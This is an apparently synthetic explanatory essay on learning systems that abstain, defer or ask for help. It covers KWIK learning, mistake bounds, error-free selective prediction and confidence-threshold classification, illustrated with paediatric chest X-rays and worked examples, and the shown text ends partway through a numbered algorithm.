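# Learning systems that know when to abstain or ask for help

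## Abstaining, deferring and asking: the basic ideas

Most machine-learning systems return an answer to every input. Some can also give no answer, pass the decision to somebody else, or ask for guidance and carry on. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues trace research on such systems back to 1970 and describe a recent revival, driven by uses in which a wrong answer is far worse than no answer.

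Chest X-rays show why the option to abstain matters. Most programs that read them have learned from images of adults. According to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, children make up less than 1% of the roughly 112,000 images in one widely used public collection and less than 2% of the 224,000 in another. If a hospital runs such a program on a one-year-old's X-ray, the program still returns a label, but the label is less reliable. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* reports an experiment in which researchers trained classifiers for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) on four adult datasets and tested them on healthy children. Among children under 11, the classifiers raised more false alarms the younger the child was, whichever dataset they had learned from. Software trained on adults can also miss real problems in children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial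 intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a review, describes adult software that caught only half of the collapsed lungs in children under two. Adjusting its alarm threshold for children raised the figure to 60%.

Many programs that read x-rays attach a score to each finding. The commercial tool in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, which learned from 262,445 adult films, gives each finding a score between 0 and 100 that is meant to reflect its certainty. Such a score need not fall when the input is unlike anything the program has learned. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* warns of the same failure in programs that identify tumours from DNA data, where a tumour type absent from the training data can, in rare instances, still get a high-confidence label.

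A more cautious reader could do one of three things with the infant's film. It could abstain, giving no reading and leaving open what happens to the film next. It could defer, sending the film to a radiologist whose reading becomes the decision. Or it could query, asking a radiologist for the correct reading, using the reply, and normally learning from it as well, so that the next infant's film is less unfamiliar.

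Everyday speech often doesn't distinguish between abstaining, deferring and asking, but they lead to different mathematics. Classic theories of abstention assign a penalty to abstaining and do not model what happens next. Theories of deferral include the person who takes over, usually called the expert, and *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) stresses that the expert may be wrong too. A sensible program for reading X-rays would therefore keep a hard film if the radiologist is likely to do even worse on it. Theories of querying mostly treat the reply as correct, or at least as the standard to aim for. When the learner is an agent (a program that chooses actions over time), the replies come from a mentor, a person or trusted program that shows or chooses the action for the present situation.

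One can put three questions to any design of this sort:

- What triggers the request?
- What does the design promise about the decisions that the system makes alone?
- How many requests does it need?

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes two triggers for abstaining. Ambiguity means that the input looks familiar but a mistake is likely, and novelty means that the input is unlike the training data. A blurred film of an adult heart is ambiguous, while the infant's film is novel. A program can be good at detecting one and miss the other. A guarantee about errors means little without the number of requests for help, and vice versa, because a program can avoid all errors by refusing every film or avoid all requests by refusing none.

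### What a guarantee assumes

In a toy version of the X-ray problem, a program is given one number for each film, the width of the heart divided by the width of the chest, and must classify the heart as normal or enlarged. Its programmer allows only rules of the form "enlarged above the cut-off *c*". These candidate rules are the hypothesis class, and learning means using labelled films to find a good *c*.

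The problem is realizable if the true rule is in the class, meaning that some cut-off labels every film correctly. Now suppose that infants need a different cut-off from adults. No single *c* is right for everybody, so the true rule lies outside the class and the problem is non-realizable. This matters for a system that is supposed to ask when in doubt. After thousands of adult films, the few cut-offs that still fit the data may all agree about an infant's film and be wrong. Agreement among the surviving hypotheses is evidence of a right answer only if one of them is right.

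Guarantees also depend on where the inputs come from. In the easier case, every film is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which is the same in training and in use, as in a hospital whose patients next year resemble last year's. When the distribution in use differs from the one in training, the change is called distribution shift. In the harder case, an adversary picks each film after seeing the program's earlier answers, and the guarantee has to hold for any sequence of films.

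The harsher version can be preferable even if the hospitals aren't malicious. *Online guarantees and AI control* points out that a guarantee for a fixed distribution is almost impossible to apply rigorously to data collected after training, because the distribution has usually changed by then. Sometimes the inputs also change in response to the system. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give the example of spammers, who rewrite their messages in reaction to filters.

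The difference between an adversary and a fixed distribution is large even for cut-offs. Suppose there are seven possible heart widths, and so eight places to put the cut-off. The adversary shows the middle width and declares the program's answer wrong, whatever it is, which leaves four cut-offs that fit. The second film leaves two, and the third leaves one. The program has made three mistakes on three films, and there is still a cut-off that fits everything the adversary has said. The program can limit its mistakes to three by always giving the answer that the majority of the remaining cut-offs give, since every mistake then eliminates at least half of them. With 1,023 widths, the number of mistakes rises to ten. If the width can be any real number, the adversary can keep halving the range of possible cut-offs and forcing mistakes forever. With a fixed distribution, the program makes far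 fewer mistakes, because after enough films the gap between the widest normal heart and the narrowest enlarged one is so small that new films seldom fall into it.

Learning theorists measure the two kinds of difficulty with two numbers. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses in a class can label in every possible way. For cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off calls a narrower heart enlarged and a wider one normal. The Littlestone dimension, named after Nick Littlestone, is the longest run of mistakes that an adversary can force while some hypothesis still fits all the labels. For cut-offs over *N* widths it is log₂(*N* + 1), rounded down, which *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (2026) proves by the halving argument. Over the whole number line it is infinite, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning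 against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains. A class with a small VC dimension is easy to learn from a fixed distribution. If the dimension is *d* and the problem is realizable, a learner needs on the order of (*d* + log(1/δ))/ε examples to bring its error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. Against an adversary, the Littlestone dimension equals the number of mistakes that the best possible algorithm makes in the worst case, a result of Littlestone's that *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* (2017) restates. It is never smaller than the VC dimension, because an adversary that adapts its questions can force at least as many mistakes as one that fixes them beforehand.

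### Regret, and what it can hide

Regret is the usual measure for a learner that has to perform while it learns. It is how much worse the learner does than a reference, such as the best rule in the hypothesis class or, for an agent with a mentor, the mentor. If the mentor would have collected 900 points over 1,000 steps and the agent collects 870, the regret is 30. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than the number of steps, *T*. Many classical bounds grow roughly like the square root of *T*. Ignoring constants, such a bound is 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, so the bound on regret per step falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and keeps falling.

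The lowest achievable regret depends on whether the learner can evaluate rules it did not follow. In prediction it can, because once tomorrow's weather is known, the learner can score every forecaster. *Online guarantees and AI control* gives the resulting regret as logarithmic in the number of rules. When the learner can evaluate a rule only by acting on it, regret generally grows in proportion to the number of rules, because the learner has to try each one.

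A predictor with low regret can still fail disastrously on any particular occasion. The same essay imagines a predictor that far exceeds human forecasters on some trivial detail but gives completely wrong answers to questions that matter. Its gains on the trivia offset those errors, so its total score equals the human one. The essay admits that this behaviour is contrived, but the guarantee does not exclude it. *Reliable prediction*, a wiki page by jessicat (2016), argues more generally that the standard bounds are too weak when the inputs change and one mistaken prediction can be catastrophic. It argues that such settings call for a predictor that is either reliable on the question at hand or signals that it may not be.

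### Heaven or Hell

The weakness is more serious for an agent that acts, since a single action can determine what is possible from then on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to a problem with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where the reward is high on every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where it is low on every later step. The agent can't leave either state, and nothing in the starting state indicates which action is which.

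Suppose each step in Heaven gives a reward of 1 and each step in Hell gives 0. If the reference policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1, the reward from every step after the first. A better algorithm does not help. Consider two worlds that look identical at the start but have the actions swapped. Any method of choosing, even a random one, picks Hell with probability at least 1/2 in one of them. Its expected regret in that world is at least (*T* − 1)/2, so the average regret per step does not go to zero as *T* grows. Adding a third action that does nothing would not help either, because an agent that always plays safe never reaches Heaven. The agent can learn which action leads to Heaven only by trying one, which risks sending it to Hell.

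Most of learning theory avoids this problem by assumption. Some researchers reset the agent periodically, or assume that it can always get from any state to any other. Some supply knowledge in advance, such as the exact list of forbidden actions. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that last measure, an agent in Hell is doing perfectly well, since all its remaining actions are equally good. Plaut and colleagues reasonably object that a self-driving car cannot compensate for a crash by driving well afterwards.

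*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) had already shown that pursuing that forgiving standard can harm an agent. The paper studies agents that are certain to approach the best performance still open to them in any environment with computable probabilities. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because a course of action it has neglected might always turn out to be better. The paper proves that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what the paper calls incapacitated, meaning so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

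The theorem assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward for ever, a condition called "No Heaven". It covers only agents whose designers cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, so it does not apply to a robot in a well-mapped warehouse but may apply to an agent with broad duties in an open world. It also does not specify when the bad outcome will occur.

With a mentor, the agent no longer has to learn the crucial information by trying actions itself. In Heaven or Hell, it needs only one query to copy the mentor's action and have zero regret. In larger worlds, an agent cannot ask about every state, so some algorithms have the agent ask only when the current state is unlike those it has already asked about.

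Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming help is available. They prefer this to assuming resets or reversibility because many high-stakes systems already work beside a person who could step in, such as a surgeon or a backup driver. The guarantee also depends on the mentor's quality, since an agent that follows its mentor into Hell has zero regret.

### Why alignment researchers took the problem up

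AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their operators intend. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) list five practical sources of accidents, and they discuss models that don't recognise their own ignorance under the heading of distribution shift. They want a model in a new setting to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or turn to a human. Some of them had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and seen them make highly confident errors on noisy ones. They also describe a wrong diagnosis so confident that no one flags it for a human to check, and an imaginary cleaning robot that washes an office pet with soap because it has never encountered one before.

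Asking for help can be difficult. When the output is complex, it may be unclear what to ask. In an emergency, there may be no time to ask. An agent that explores may need approval for more actions than a human can judge, or need it faster than a human can give it. The agent therefore has to work out for itself which actions are risky, and it needs something safe to do while it waits.

Taylor and colleagues treat nearly the same problem, which they call inductive ambiguity identification. The task is to detect the cases that the training data leave undecided. They retell a parable about an army that trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. It did suspiciously well, and the researchers found that all the Soviet tanks had been photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network had learned to classify by brightness. A footnote gives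 a perhaps better-attested case from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory had a classifier that told insects apart by the size of the bubbles in the microscope slides. The agenda calls for a learner that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud and ask about one.

They want guarantees that after some period the system will make no significant mistakes, and they reject methods that are right only 95% of the time, since one error could be intolerable. This drew them to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the system predicts only when all the hypotheses not yet ruled out agree.

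Such guarantees assume realizability, which is doubtful for systems working in the open world. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk on the same agenda, says that the actual universe will not be in the hypothesis class, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the learner. A richer class only postpones the problem. Amodei and colleagues observe that even if the class contains all computer programs, a finite amount of data only allows learning among programs up to some length, and the program that describes nature, if there is one, may be longer. Taylor and colleagues say that a learner should ideally notice when none of its hypotheses fits the world and flag its predictions accordingly. The one existing framework they cite for this handles some cases, but they call its limitations severe.

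## Predicting only when all remaining hypotheses agree

KWIK learning began as an explanation of why some programs explore efficiently. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) noticed that several trial-and-error learning algorithms tracked which facts they had estimated accurately. The researchers turned this tracking into a definition that applies to any prediction problem.

The learner starts with a hypothesis class and two numbers, ε and δ. An adversary picks the true rule from the class and then, at every step, picks an input. The learner either predicts the output or answers "don't know". After a "don't know" it receives the correct output, possibly with noise. After a prediction it receives nothing. The definition makes two demands:

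- With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in the whole run is within ε of the truth. A single bad prediction makes the run a failure.
- The number of "don't know" answers stays below a bound that depends on ε, δ and the hypothesis class, and that ideally grows no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

The learner receives the right answer whenever it says "don't know", so each "don't know" is a query as well as an abstention. The bound limits how many queries the learner makes but not when, so the last one could come after years of use.

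KWIK borrows from two older models of learning. The earlier sample-size formula for a fixed distribution belongs to the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model, and the halving argument about cut-offs belongs to the mistake-bound model.

| Model | Source of the inputs | When the learner sees correct answers | What the theory limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAC | A fixed distribution | During an initial training period | Errors after training |
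| Mistake bound | An adversary | After each mistake | Total mistakes |
| KWIK | An adversary | After each "don't know" | Total "don't know" answers |

The framework allows adversarially chosen inputs because an exploring agent influences its own inputs. Its next input depends on its current action, which depends on what it has learned, so no fixed distribution describes its data. A guarantee that holds for every sequence of inputs covers this case.

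A KWIK learner becomes a mistake-bound learner with the same bound if it guesses wherever it would have answered "don't know". The reverse conversion can make the bound exponentially larger.

### The enumeration algorithm

The most basic general KWIK algorithm, enumeration, works for any finite hypothesis class if the labels contain no noise. It keeps the version space, which is the list of hypotheses that fit every label so far. For each new input, it computes the output of every hypothesis on the list. If the outputs are all the same, the algorithm returns that output. Otherwise, it answers "don't know", receives the label and deletes every hypothesis whose output doesn't match it.

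This algorithm meets the definition. The true hypothesis fits every label, so the algorithm never deletes it, and any unanimous output must be correct. The algorithm makes a query only when two hypotheses on the list differ. At most one of the two can match the label, so each query deletes at least one hypothesis. Because the true hypothesis always stays, the algorithm makes at most |H| − 1 queries for a class of |H| hypotheses.

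Li and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a bar whose *n* regulars include one instigator and one peacemaker. A fight breaks out whenever the instigator is there without the peacemaker, and the owner wants to predict fights from who is present. A program that memorised outcomes might have to ask about all 2^*n* groups, but enumeration considers only the *n*(*n* − 1) ways of assigning the two roles. With 20 regulars, there are 1,048,576 groups but only 380 hypotheses, so enumeration makes at most 379 queries.

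With three regulars, Ann, Ben and Carl, there are six hypotheses. One evening Ann and Ben come in without Carl. There will be a fight if Carl is the peacemaker and no fight otherwise, so the program answers "don't know". A fight breaks out. This leaves two hypotheses, in which Carl is the peacemaker and either Ann or Ben is the instigator. The program can now predict the outcome for every group except Ann alone and Ben alone, even though it hasn't identified the instigator.

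Some infinite classes are just as easy. Suppose the program has to predict the distance from any given place to an unknown point on a map. The first reply puts the point somewhere on a circle. A reply from another place narrows it down to at most two positions, where the two circles meet. A third reply identifies the point, unless the third place is on the line through the first two. In that case the program doesn't need to ask, because both candidate positions are equally far from it. Three queries are therefore always enough.

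A program can also require whole learning algorithms to agree before it makes a prediction. In another example from Li and colleagues, the data either follow a straight line or give the distance to an unknown point on the number line, and the program runs a KWIK learner for each possibility. Input 2 gives output 2, and input 8 gives output 4. The distance learner infers that the point is at 4 and predicts 3 for input 1. The line learner infers a slope of 1/3 and predicts 5/3. Because their predictions differ, the program queries the correct output, which is 3, and drops the line learner. With *k* learners, such disagreements add at most *k* − 1 queries to those the learners would have made separately, because each disagreement eliminates at least one learner.

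### How a guess can stay wrong forever

A small navigation problem shows why an exploring agent should distinguish what its data settle from what merely fits them. The agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three routes. Three numbers describe each stretch of road, and the cost of the stretch is a weighted sum of these numbers. The agent knows the numbers but not the weights, which are 1, 2 and 0. It finds out what a stretch costs only by travelling it. Each route includes four stretches described by [1, 1, 1], which cost 3 each. The routes differ in their other stretches:

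| Route | Other stretches | True cost | Cost if all weights were 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | [0, 0, 1] twice | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

(Li and colleagues give the bottom route's cost as 15 in one place and 14 in another. The stretches add up to 14.)

The agent tries the middle route first because it has the fewest stretches. An ordinary learner might then guess that all the weights are 1, which fits every cost it has observed. Under this guess the middle route has the lowest total cost, so the agent keeps taking it, observes the costs it predicted, and never discovers that the top route's total is lower. More data cannot correct the guess, because the guess determines which data the agent collects.

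A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from the data, whatever the weights are. Since [0, 1, 1] equals [1, 1, 1] minus [1, 0, 0], its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2. The bottom route therefore costs 14, and the agent can rule it out without trying it. But no combination of the observed stretches produces [0, 0, 1], so the learner answers "don't know" for it. The agent provisionally assumes that such stretches are free, tries the top route and finds that they are.

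The same reasoning gives a general bound. Whenever the agent takes a route that isn't the cheapest, it learns the cost of at least one stretch that it could not have calculated from the costs it already knew. If *d* numbers describe each stretch, the agent can take such a route at most *d* times.

### The cost of noise

All the replies so far were exact. Suppose instead that the learner has to predict the probability that a biased coin lands heads, and each query returns the result of one flip. The natural algorithm answers "don't know" for the first *T* flips and then predicts the observed share of heads. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value, shows that *T* = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) flips are enough. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 185 flips, whereas one query would be enough if each reply gave the probability itself.

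Extra precision requires many more additional flips here than extra confidence does. Halving δ raises the number of flips from 185 to 220, while reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 instead raises it from 185 to 18,445.

Noise increases the number of queries much more for linear prediction. With exact replies, a learner needs at most *d* queries to predict a weighted sum of *d* numbers. With noisy replies, Li and colleagues report a bound of order *d*³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is ten million for ten numbers and ε = 0.1. Their algorithm predicts from a least-squares fit when it has enough data close to the new input, and makes a query otherwise. The bound is this large partly because the adversary is strong. In the survey *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, Balsubramani (2015) cites a bound of order *d*/ε² for a weaker adversary that does not adapt to the learner, which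 is a thousand for the same values.

### From "don't know" to exploration

R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, was one of the models for KWIK. An R-max agent moves among a finite number of states, and each action in each state leads to the possible next states with fixed but unknown probabilities. For *n* states and *m* actions there are *n*²*m* such probabilities. The agent can learn each one as it would learn the bias of a coin, which takes on the order of (*n*²*m*/ε²) ln(*nm*/δ) queries in total.

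For example, with ten states and four actions, there are 400 coins. To estimate all of them to within 0.1 with probability 0.95, Hoeffding's inequality requires 485 flips of each. Each step flips ten coins at once, because it shows whether the agent landed in each of the ten states. The agent therefore needs to try each of the 40 combinations of state and action 485 times, for a total of 19,400 informative steps.

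When the agent has too few observations of an action, the learner outputs "don't know", and the agent plans as though that action led to the highest possible reward forever. The plan that looks best is either close to the best plan or likely to lead the agent to something it has yet to learn. The KWIK bound limits how much there is to learn, so it limits the number of steps on which the agent follows a poor plan.

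R-max uses "don't know" as a reason to try something, which is the opposite of caution. In the Heaven or Hell problem, it would assume both actions lead to the maximum reward and take one. KWIK guarantees that the predictions are accurate, but the designer has to decide what the agent should do when it has no prediction.

A teacher can help with things that an agent learns badly alone. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, give the example of a combination lock with *n* switches. An agent might need 2^*n* steps to open it, whereas a teacher can demonstrate the right setting once. Their agent explores by itself wherever its learner outputs "don't know", and relies on demonstrations for rules like the lock's, which no KWIK learner can learn efficiently.

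Before each attempt, the agent tells the teacher how much reward it expects to get. The teacher gives a demonstration only if this figure is clearly lower than what the teacher would get. In a simulated world of toy blocks, the agent needed demonstrations to learn the conditions under which an action works, but learned on its own how often actions fail by chance. An overconfident agent reports a high figure, and the teacher deliberately lets it learn from its own mistakes. This saves the teacher's time when a failed attempt wastes only a few steps, but it would be a bad policy when errors are irreversible.

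### The price of never being wrong

For some very simple classes, an adversary can force enumeration to make all |H| − 1 queries. If hearts can have 1,023 different widths, there are 1,024 possible cut-offs between normal and enlarged. A program that always follows the majority of the remaining cut-offs makes at most ten mistakes. A program that may not make any mistakes has to ask whenever the cut-offs disagree. The adversary can start with the narrowest heart, which one cut-off classifies as enlarged and the other 1,023 classify as normal. The program asks, and the reply "normal" eliminates only one cut-off. The adversary then presents the other widths in increasing order, and the program ends up making 1,023 queries.

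Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give the general condition in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*. The adversary can force |H| − 1 queries if, for every set of two or more hypotheses, there is an input on which exactly one of them differs from all the others.

The difference is larger for a password-like class, where exactly one of the 2^*n* strings of *n* bits is positive and each hypothesis names a different string. A learner that always predicts "negative" makes one mistake, which reveals the password. If no mistakes are allowed, the learner has to ask about every new string until it finds the positive one or only one string is left. For 20 bits, it could need 1,048,575 queries.

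Conjunctions, rules of the form "positive if all of these conditions hold", are more useful in practice and also hard. A mistake-bound learner can answer "negative" whenever it is unsure. Each positive case it gets wrong shows that some conditions it had treated as necessary are not, so it makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes with *n* variables. According to Li and colleagues, a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) queries, because it has to learn from negative cases, which show that at least one necessary condition failed but not which one. With 40 variables, the mistake-bound learner makes at most 41 mistakes, while the KWIK learner may need roughly a million queries.

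Conjunctions are common in planning. In the blocks world of Walsh and colleagues, for instance, the agent can put one block on another only if it is holding the first and nothing is on top of the second. This is why their agent needs a teacher for such conditions.

### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues show that allowing the learner a few mistakes can greatly reduce the number of queries. In their version, the learner may make at most *k* mistakes, and it sees the correct answer after every input, even when it made a prediction.

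For *k* = 1 and the 1,024 cut-offs, the algorithm counts how many of the remaining cut-offs give each label. If fewer than 32 give the minority label, it predicts the majority's label. Otherwise it answers "don't know". Each "don't know" eliminates at least 32 cut-offs, so the algorithm can give at most 32 such answers before its first mistake. A mistake means the majority was wrong, so fewer than 32 cut-offs are left. Ordinary enumeration can then finish with fewer than 32 further "don't know" answers. The total is under 64, compared with 1,023 when the program may not make any mistakes.

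In general, the algorithm makes at most *k* mistakes and (*k* + 1)|H|^(1/(*k*+1)) queries. In the cut-off example, allowing two mistakes reduces the bound to 30 queries, and allowing four reduces it to 20. If ten mistakes are allowed, majority voting needs no queries.

Adjusting the threshold after every input improves the bound for *k* = 1 from 2√|H| to √(2|H|), or about 45 queries for the cut-offs. The same formula solves a puzzle in which someone with two identical eggs has to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, the only safe method is to go up one floor at a time from the bottom, and the adversary forces the same method on a program that isn't allowed to make mistakes. With two eggs, the person can skip floors until the first egg breaks.

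Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. A spam filter can make one without serious harm. But the goal of the MIRI agenda is to build systems that avoid even a single intolerable error, and the adversary in this model chooses which inputs the system gets wrong.

For some classes, the learner can at least choose the kind of mistake it makes. Sayedi and colleagues have an algorithm for disjunctions ("positive if any of these is present"). It is like finding out which of *n* foods cause an allergic reaction. Each food is a known allergen, known to be safe, or undecided. The program predicts a reaction to any meal with a known allergen and no reaction to a meal of only safe foods. When a meal has undecided foods but no known allergen, the program answers "don't know" if exactly one food is undecided, and the outcome shows whether that food is safe. If two or more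 are undecided, it predicts a reaction, and if that prediction is wrong, all the undecided foods in the meal are safe.

Each query settles at least one food, and each mistake settles at least two. The program therefore makes at most *n*/2 mistakes, and if it makes *M* mistakes, it makes at most *n* − 2*M* queries. Every mistake is a false alarm, so the program never declares a dangerous meal safe. A more elaborate version lowers the maximum number of mistakes to *n*/3 and makes up to 3*n*/2 − 3*M* queries.

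This algorithm is also fast, because it sorts foods instead of listing all 2^*n* hypotheses. Enumeration and its relaxed version must keep such a list, which is impossible for most classes of interest. For linear boundaries, Sayedi and colleagues replace the exact count of votes with an estimate. In practice, Balsubramani explains, the program draws random boundaries from those that fit the data and counts how many give each label. The method requires a gap between the two kinds of points, so that the set of boundaries that fit can't shrink to almost nothing.

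### When no hypothesis is right

If infants need a different cut-off from adults, the cut-offs that still fit the adult films may all classify a healthy infant's heart as enlarged, and enumeration will then make a wrong prediction.

Under the KWIK protocol, the program receives a label only after it outputs "don't know", so this mistake is never corrected and the program will repeat it with the next infant. In enumeration, an empty list of hypotheses would show that the true rule was not in the class, but with only two possible labels the list never becomes empty. The program receives a label only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them predicted whichever label it receives. Noise can cause the same problem, because one wrong label may permanently remove the true hypothesis.

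In the protocol of Sayedi and colleagues, the learner sees every correct answer, so the answer for the first infant would rule out every remaining hypothesis and expose the problem. A hospital that wanted this protection would have to check some of the program's confident readings as well as the ones it asks about.

Li and colleagues left open the problem of learning when the true rule is outside the class. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, address this problem by allowing the class to contain only an approximation of the true rule. They show that a learner that is efficient in this weaker sense still produces an agent that explores efficiently. They also find that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems.

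### Error-free prediction on a fixed distribution

The idea of a learner that abstains instead of making a mistake is older than KWIK. Sayedi and colleagues mention earlier work by Rivest and Sloan (1988), called reliable learning. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener applied the idea to the ordinary setting, where a program learns from a training set and then sees no more labels. Balsubramani describes their method, the Consistent Selective Strategy, as essentially enumeration in a single batch. The program finds all the hypotheses that fit the training set, predicts when they agree and abstains when they don't.

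If the problem is realizable, the program never makes an error, for the same reason as before. The new result concerns abstentions. Let |X| be the number of possible inputs and *m* the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of inputs on which the program abstains is at most

((ln 2) · min(|H|, |X|) + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

For the 1,024 cut-offs, 10,000 training films and δ = 0.05, this gives 7.1%. The true figure is much lower. The program abstains on a new film only if the heart's width falls between those of the widest normal heart and the narrowest enlarged one in the training set. The new film then shows either the widest normal heart or the narrowest enlarged one among all 10,001 films. Each film is equally likely to have come last, so the chance of abstaining is at most 2 in 10,001. With the same class, an adversary can force 1,023 queries.

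The program makes no errors as long as the true rule is in the class, whatever inputs it receives. The limit on abstentions also requires that the inputs it receives after training come from the same distribution as the training set. If the patients change but the same cut-off still classifies everyone correctly, the program still makes no errors but abstains more often.

No other method that is certain to avoid errors can abstain less. Suppose another program predicts a label for an input on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. At least one of those hypotheses gives the opposite label. That hypothesis fits the whole training set, so it could be the true one, in which case the prediction would be wrong. This argument does not apply to a program that is allowed a small probability of error.

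The method can fail when the hypothesis class is infinite. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's counterexample, the hypotheses are straight lines in a plane, with positive points along one arc and negative points along another. Many lines separate the arcs perfectly, so the problem is realizable. But because the arcs are curved, there is nearly always a line that classifies every training point correctly but separates a new point from the others on its arc. The program therefore abstains with probability 1, however many examples it is trained on.

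Another version handles problems in which no hypothesis is perfect. It keeps every hypothesis whose error rate on the training set is within a margin of the lowest, and again predicts only when they all agree. The margin is 4√(2(*d* ln(2e*m*/*d*) + ln(8/δ))/*m*), where *d* is the VC dimension and e is the base of natural logarithms. For cut-offs, with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 films, the margin is about 23 percentage points, so the program has to keep many poor cut-offs, which will cause it to abstain. With a million films, the margin shrinks to 2.6 points.

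The program can check for agreement without storing all these hypotheses. For each new input, it finds the best hypothesis that gives the opposite label to the overall best hypothesis. If the training error of that opposing hypothesis is within the margin, the program abstains.

Under some conditions on how the errors are distributed, the program's error rate on the inputs it accepts is, with high probability, no higher than that of the best hypothesis on the same inputs. This is a weaker guarantee than making no errors. If infants make up 1% of the films, the best single cut-off probably suits adults, and a program can do as well as that cut-off while misreading the infants' films.

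## Abstaining below a confidence threshold

Checking whether all the remaining hypotheses agree is impractical for a neural network because its hypothesis class is too large to search. Most practical systems use a simpler method, giving each prediction a confidence score and abstaining when the score falls below a threshold. This method does not guarantee zero errors, but it aims to keep errors rare among the predictions the system does make.

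Researchers call this design selective classification. A selective classifier combines a classifier *f*, which assigns a label to every input, with a selection function *g*, which returns 1 if the system should give that label and 0 if it should abstain. Coverage is the share of inputs for which *g* returns 1. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs.

Suppose a program reads ten films and gets two wrong, the ones it ranked fifth and tenth in confidence. If it answers on all ten, its risk is 20%. If it abstains on the two it is least sure of, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 1/8, or 12.5%. If it answers only on the top four, it makes no errors. The risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at every coverage. Selective risk does not always fall as coverage shrinks. Here, cutting coverage from 60% to 50% raises it from 1/6 to 1/5, because the program drops a film it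 had read correctly.

The usual confidence score for a neural network is the softmax response, which is the largest output of the softmax layer. This layer, the last in most classifiers, turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, one for each class. The softmax response looks like a probability, but it may differ a good deal from the actual chance that the prediction is right.

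### Chow's rule

If the losses from errors and abstentions are known, they determine the best threshold. Let a correct answer have a loss of 0, an error a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of *c*. If the most probable class has probability *p*, answering with it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, and any less probable class would have a higher one. The system should therefore answer when 1 − *p* ≤ *c*, or equivalently when *p* ≥ 1 − *c*. *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (Yildirim, Ozer and Davulcu, 2019) credits C. K. Chow with the framework behind this rule.

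Suppose a wrong reading costs a hospital $1,000 on average and each abstention costs $100. Then *c* is 0.1, and the program should answer when *p* is at least 0.9.

| Probability of the top class | Expected cost of answering | Cost of abstaining | Chow's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | $10 | $100 | Answer |
| 0.93 | $70 | $100 | Answer |
| 0.85 | $150 | $100 | Abstain |
| 0.60 | $400 | $100 | Abstain |

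The rule costs $280 for these four films, compared with $630 for always answering and $400 for always abstaining. With only two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 1/2, so a program should never abstain if abstaining costs at least half as much as an error.

The rule needs accurate probabilities. If the program reports 0.95 for films it reads correctly only 80% of the time, it will keep answering at an expected cost of $200 when abstaining would cost $100. The rule also needs the costs, which can be hard to state. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that anyone could put sensible prices on an autopilot's errors and on its handing back control. Costs may also vary from case to case. As Yildirim and colleagues point out, a $50 fraud investigation makes no sense for a $5 transaction, however uncertain the program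 is.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv let the user choose an error rate instead of prices. Their method takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, a target risk *r*\*, a permitted probability of failure δ, and *m* labelled inputs that the classifier did not see in training. It then searches for the lowest threshold that meets the target:

1. Sort the labelled inputs by confidence and put the threshold at the middle one.
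2. Count the *n* inputs at or above the threshold and the *k* errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound *b* on the true selective risk, by solving Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n*−*j*) = δ/⌈log₂ *m*⌉, where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *k*.
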